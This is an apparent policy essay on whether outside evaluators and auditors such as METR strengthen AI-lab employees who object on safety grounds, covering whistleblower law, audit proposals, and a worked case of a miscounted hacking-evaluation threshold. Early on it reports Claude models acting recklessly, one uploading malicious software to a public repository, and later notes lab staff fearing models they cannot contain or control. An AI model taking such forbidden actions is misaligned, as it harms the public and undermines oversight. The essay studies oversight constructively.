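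The permission to speak is probably the most valuable of these terms for a dissenter, because it lets an engineer who disagrees with the official account explain why and show the evidence. An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement can usually confirm very little to an outsider, and Thiokol's lawyers told witnesses to volunteer nothing. However, permission to speak does not by itself protect the engineer from retaliation.

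In July Anthropic gave an official account of the incidents, which others could dispute. It described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of an exercise. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

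Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, but later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes the letter. It also reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

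Anthropic says it changed its view because it had more time and better methods. The prospect of METR reading the same transcripts may also have encouraged it to be more candid. Some of its researchers may have doubted the first account and eventually won the argument, but Anthropic's description does not mention any such disagreement.

### Has any of this strengthened a dissenter?

The evidence that outside reviews improve information is fairly strong. Anthropic corrected its statements about training, revised two reports, and found a break-in it had missed. In each case, a document records the change and links it to METR's work.

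Evidence that an evaluator has strengthened someone who objected would show an employee raising a concern, a manager refusing to act on it, and the manager then giving way because an evaluator agreed with the employee or might find out. Such first-hand accounts are hard to find. The closest case is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose criticisms the company showed to METR and then published. But Anthropic had asked the team for a critique, and neither Ziegler nor Hubinger has said that they won an argument they would have lost without METR's involvement.

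The gap has innocent explanations. METR's engagements are recent, and confidentiality agreements cover much of what happened in them. An employee who won an argument this way would have little reason to embarrass the manager by announcing it. Evaluators may also talk mostly to the people a lab assigns to them, who tend to have written the report under review.

The best-known first-hand account of a lab employee going over managers' heads comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to keep out foreign spies, and he later shared it with members of the board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the personnel department had formally warned him for sharing it, and that when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his concerns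 led to his departure. Because he went to directors, his case is limited evidence about what happens when staff go to an outside evaluator such as METR, but it may have discouraged colleagues from trying either.

### Channels inside the labs

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal acts, were little help because many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. OpenAI had just dropped contract terms under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

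The labs have since set up more formal channels. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's safety policy of the same month promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously. Such a channel works best when the policy makes firm commitments. Calvin complained that Anthropic's 2026 version had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but either way employees can no longer report a breach of that commitment.

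### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some lab employees much stronger protection than they had in 2024. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and retaliation claims use the same "contributing factor" test as Sarbanes-Oxley.

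Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not require, and report the disclosures at least once a quarter to officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to act, but it does not name external evaluators or the press. A safety researcher who tells METR that a report is misleading therefore depends on the company's permission and goodwill, much as an accountant who goes only to the external auditor has uncertain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. Covered employees do not include contractors, or engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of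 the law.

SB 53 also makes developers publish a safety framework and follow it. This should help dissenters, because a company that breaks its framework also breaks the law. But each company writes its own. Calvin also complained that, alongside its main safety policy, Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contained nothing binding on how it uses models internally. If that is correct, an Anthropic employee worried about an internal model would have to rely on the provision about catastrophic danger, which is harder to satisfy.

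New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. That law is broader than California's in some ways, because it covers contractors and former employees and protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public.

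The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign its safety chapter to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It also treats active reporting channels and the absence of retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than directly prohibiting retaliation.

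The EU's whistleblower directive offers firmer protection in Europe. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and former staff. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a confidential reporting tool. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer sells its models in Europe.

These protections could shrink or grow. According to Mowshowitz, a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and once a lab's shares are listed, section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers its staff. That could help a safety researcher who suspects the company of defrauding shareholders, for example by knowingly making a false statement about how well it can control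 its models.

### Doubts about release

By late 2026, many safety concerns inside the labs went beyond the wording of a report. On November 24, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop.

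OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In their replies, the companies did not dismiss the employees' concerns, but neither committed to a test that a model would have to pass.

It is unclear how many employees "many" means, or how many of them had already objected internally. Those who spoke to a reporter took a legal risk, since SB 53 does not cover disclosures to the press. Both companies responded publicly to them, which they would not normally do after an internal complaint or a conversation with an evaluator.

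Staff were also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies permanently. That could reduce outside scrutiny, though an employee worried about the public might welcome it, because a lab has no need to arrange a pre-release test for a model it never releases. The outsiders best placed to hear about the model's behaviour would then be those already working inside the company.

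## How far do the older cases apply to AI labs?

The outsiders who examine AI labs have less authority than financial auditors, the FAA or the NRC. But leverage also depends on timing, money and how much the organisation needs the person objecting. AI researchers are better placed on some of these points than the engineers at Boeing or Thiokol were.

| | Listed US companies | Boeing | Millstone | AI labs in the US |
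|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to check against | Accounting rules | Airworthiness rules | NRC rules and restart criteria | Mostly the lab's own safety framework |
| Legal duty to admit outsiders | Yearly audit | FAA approval of designs and aircraft | NRC licence and a special order | None for outside audits |
| Outsiders' power to stop things | Auditor can withhold a clean opinion | FAA can withhold certificates | NRC could block the restart | None over a release |
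| Who pays | The company | Boeing pays unit members | The company | Donors and labs |
| Time available | 13 days at WorldCom, from Cooper's approach to the announcement | About six months in the dispute over computer networks | More than two years of shutdown | Often days or weeks before a release |
| Supply of outsiders | A large profession | FAA specialists | NRC staff and consultants | A few hundred specialists |

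### Outsiders with little authority

The lack of an agreed standard hurts employees most when they argue about how much risk is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no widely accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing the most capable AI systems, and few substantive safety standards in law. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore has no agreed standard to cite. This matters less in disputes about facts, because labs set thresholds for their own tests and anyone with the logs can check whether a reported score is right.

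The lack of a legal duty also weakens the dissenter's position, because a lab can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes. How much this matters depends on the lab. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had established relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They were not aware of any outside testing of Chinese models before release. Meta has since joined METR's assessment of four companies.

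Congress protected Thiokol's engineers by threatening the company's contracts with NASA. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Such a requirement could create a similar threat, but they acknowledge that some developers do not sell to governments. A lab with millions of private customers also has less to fear from losing one contract than Thiokol did.

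An evaluator funded by donations has no audit fee to lose, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors are more honest when the companies they inspect do not choose and pay them. But the evaluator still needs the lab's permission to see the next model, and a manager may discount its findings if its donors are known to worry about AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking at payment by insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator, but they recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence on how they work.

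The shortage of evaluators is a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, including roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes further hiring, partly funded by donors. WorldCom could replace Andersen with another large firm within about two months. But if METR dismisses a lab employee's concern, few other organisations could offer an informed second opinion, and they would need the lab's permission to see the evidence.

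### Short release cycles

Major models come out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, and outside reviews are slow by comparison. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February 11 sabotage report 29 days later, on March 12. An employee who discovers a problem shortly before a release is unlikely to get a considered outside opinion in time.

It is also hard to win an argument in the weeks before a release. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told 80,000 Hours that by then the lab has already spent a huge amount on training the model and its own staff are eager to use it. Barnes would prefer labs to assess the risk before training starts and again partway through. METR now thinks that periodic reviews of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than tests tied to one model's release. Periodic reviews would also suit dissenters better, because a manager gives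 up less by acting on an objection when no release is near.

In one respect, though, the AI researcher has more time than Roger Boisjoly had at Thiokol. A shuttle launch is irreversible, but a lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after release. Barnes suggested that delaying a release could do harm if it stopped outsiders from noticing that a model was dangerous before the lab built a stronger one. But a lab can't recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work) or a thief has stolen them, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm that has already happened.

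### What AI staff can lose

Scarce skills probably help AI staff more than anything else. Gomez and colleagues say that people who can test models for dangerous abilities are hard to find, and a researcher fired by one lab can often join a rival. Boisjoly, by contrast, specialised in the seals of one company's rockets and ended up on disability pay. As Hirschman's argument suggests, being able to leave easily gives researchers' objections more weight, but it may also mean that the most worried researchers leave.

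Labs also rely on their staff's judgement as evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, drew on a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives the number surveyed as 16. In a group that small, one person's disagreement can visibly change the result.

Public attention gives AI staff another advantage. The employees who spoke to Axios in November got public answers from two companies, which a finance clerk with doubts about a reserve could hardly expect. But attention is unreliable, because journalists will cover a warning that a model could escape more readily than a complaint that someone scored a test wrongly, even if the complaint has better evidence.

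Many AI experts, however, hold shares in their company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues note that shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. Suppose a researcher has shares worth $3 million and would forfeit $1 million of them by leaving now. A delay that lowers the share price by 2% would cost the researcher $60,000, but dismissal would cost $1 million. The fear of losing shares they haven't yet earned may therefore do more to keep people quiet than the wish for a higher price. Colleagues who hold shares may also resent the delay.

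Confidentiality is also harder to challenge at an AI lab than it was at Thiokol, because a lab can reasonably argue that details of a dangerous model would help criminals or foreign spies. It can use that argument to restrict what employees may show outsiders even when its real concern is embarrassment.

### Allies or substitutes?

The most persuasive argument that evaluators will strengthen safety teams is that the prospect of outside review gives staff a good reason to resist pressure before a dispute arises. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on these teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. A researcher who expects an outsider to ask for the logs can refuse without accusing the manager of anything. Tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes have already found problems that developers fixed before release. Outside assessments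 also create work that only insiders can do. METR thanked staff at all four companies in its 2026 assessment for their substantial effort.

A flaw everyone wants fixed is different from an objection that managers have rejected. A lab can welcome an evaluator's list of bugs and still overrule a researcher who wants to postpone the release. The evaluator may never ask about the disputed test, and it can't delay the release even if it does.

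A lab might use evaluators to do without some of its safety staff. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. But its report also recommends outside experts as a way to get specialised knowledge without keeping large permanent teams for every risk. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, probably no more than a few senior researchers cost in a year. A contractor is also easier to drop than an employee and less likely to hear about a bad decision informally.

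Outside evaluators still seem unlikely to replace internal safety staff entirely. There are too few of them, and much of their work is checking tests that the lab's own staff have to run first. A lab could more plausibly cut a specialised group, such as its biologists, and bring in outsiders before each release. The Forum's statement would not prevent that, because it describes members' practices but does not bind them.

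Managers could also use a favourable review to deflect concerns. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a lab's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier model that only employees use. An employee worried about the internal model may then hear that the company has passed its audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report state its scope, its exclusions and how much confidence it justifies, and that its conclusions lapse when the system changes.

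This would help if the employee could see the report. Under the proposal, the board and senior executives would receive the full report, while other employees "could" receive a lightly redacted one. A manager who has the full report can quote it selectively to a researcher who has only the public summary. But managers can already cite the lab's own tests to deflect criticism, and an outside auditor is freer to contradict them than the lab's staff are.

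The security objection is also serious. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, and every outsider with access is another possible target. An evaluator that works for several labs might carry ideas from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks by making outsiders work on site, giving them monitored computers or dividing the secrets among several people.

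These precautions disadvantage dissenters. If an auditor may use only the lab's computers, the lab can probably find out who sent the auditor a file. The Forum also wants assessors to get only the minimum information they need. That is sensible security, but if the manager whose decision is in dispute sets the minimum, assessors may not get the relevant logs.

### The auditors' proposal

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident one can be in an audit's conclusions. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and they gave the dates in January 2026.

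| Level | Length | What auditors can learn from staff | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams; records of decisions and escalated concerns | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
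| 3, high | Several years | Interviews with all relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Interviews at short notice; rewards for exposing hidden computing power | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

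Under their independence rules, an auditor's pay may not depend on the findings, and the lead auditor may not directly own shares in the lab. At level 3, the money must come from someone other than the lab. Audit firms should also avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often become concerned when one client provides 10 or 15% of a firm's fees, but the authors think that threshold may be too strict for AI, because an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each.

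An employee who disagrees with the lab's safety case, its documented argument that a system is safe enough, would get little from a level 1 audit, in which auditors largely take the company's word. A level 2 audit would help much more, because auditors would check most or all of the safety case, repeat a sample of the lab's own tests and read the records of escalated concerns. A written objection could therefore reach them without its author doing anything further. But they would interview only some of the staff, and might never meet the employee who disagrees.

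The paper mentions protected whistleblowing channels mainly as a safeguard for the highest levels, where auditors must rule out deliberate deception. Most employees would therefore have to wait for an auditor to come to them. The paper says its plans would benefit strongly from better whistleblower protection, but treats that as a separate reform. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though the rules they propose would also restrict their employers.

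### The internal auditors' proposal

Gomez and colleagues propose putting the auditor inside the lab. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, work separately from the product and safety teams, and have no bonus or other incentive tied to releasing models. Auditors would examine the models, the systems around them, and the lab's governance, including who can override a safety decision and whether concerns reach the right people.

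They favour "co-sourcing", in which the chief audit executive plans the work and hires outside specialists for parts of it. The most sensitive material could stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone, while the specialists relied on answers that someone inside had checked. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the specialists might never see the raw logs needed to settle a dispute.

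The governance audit comes closest to what a dissenter needs, because it checks whether managers followed the lab's own procedure for dealing with objections. It is also fairly cheap, since it relies mainly on interviews and documents. But the direct line to the board protects the auditor, not the employee. The proposal's main text has auditors interview employees but does not set up a way for employees to bring a complaint. The audit also covers the safety team, so a researcher may find the auditor questioning the team's work as sharply as the manager's.

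The two proposals differ on who should be in charge. Brundage and colleagues make an outside lead auditor responsible for the whole audit and do not think internal audit alone is independent enough to reassure the public. Gomez and colleagues leave the audit plan to the chief audit executive and the board. An employee with a complaint about a board decision would be better off with the outside lead auditor, but the internal auditor might handle a complaint about a middle manager better because they are always there and already know how the lab works.

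### Nine days before release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in nine days. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can complete at least 20% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and the safety case reports 36 successes, or 18%. A safety researcher reads the logs and finds that 30 attempts crashed because of a fault in the testing software. The lab counted them all as failures. Without them the score is

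36 / 170 ≈ 21%

The researcher's manager replies that the lab has always counted crashes as failures and that the safety case is finished.

Rerunning the 30 crashed tasks would resolve most of this. Four more successes would bring the score to 40 out of 200, which is the threshold. If the model does as well on these tasks as on the other 170, the chance of at least four successes is about 90%. With three or fewer, the score stays under 20% and the release can go ahead. The rerun might take a day, so the researcher needs someone who can insist on it.

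A level 1 auditor would probably not discover the problem, because it would run its own tests and accept the lab's description of the other tests. The researcher could tell the auditor directly, but California's SB 53 does not clearly protect a report made only to an evaluator. The manager would also easily guess the source, since few people have read the logs.

At level 2 the auditor would already have been working with the lab for months and could ask to repeat the test. If no one prompted it and it repeated 5 of the lab's 25 tests at random, it would have a 20% chance of picking this one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating results that fall close to a threshold, which would improve those odds. Under the proposal, if the lab refused without a good reason to hand over the logs, the auditor should assume the worst.

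The auditor still could not stop the release. It could refuse to confirm that the lab had followed its own release rules, and the board would learn of the refusal from the full report. The prospect of a refusal would worry a manager who needed the confirmation before the release, but not one who expected the report a month later. A level 3 auditor would follow release decisions as they happened and might read about the crashes in the lab's internal messages. In January, however, Brundage and colleagues thought such audits were very difficult at best.

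Under the internal audit design, the researcher could approach the chief audit executive, if the lab's rules allowed it. Gomez and colleagues allow unscheduled reviews when something unexpected happens, but these take six to eight weeks. A review that began nine days before the release would finish 33 to 47 days after it. The chief audit executive would do better to skip the review and ask the board for a one-day test, perhaps run by an outside specialist already under contract, since negotiating a new contract could easily take all nine days.

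Such a small request would also be easier for the manager to accept. A manager who would oppose a two-month investigation might agree to a one-day delay to avoid explaining a refusal to the board. The researcher would still depend on that manager for the next performance review, and neither design gives an auditor any say in that review.

Even if the lab released the model on schedule, the full review could still lead it to withdraw the model or add the missing safeguards, though only after customers had used it for more than a month. With a new release about every 110 days, the findings would at least arrive before the next one. Without them, the lab might run the same test on the same faulty software again.
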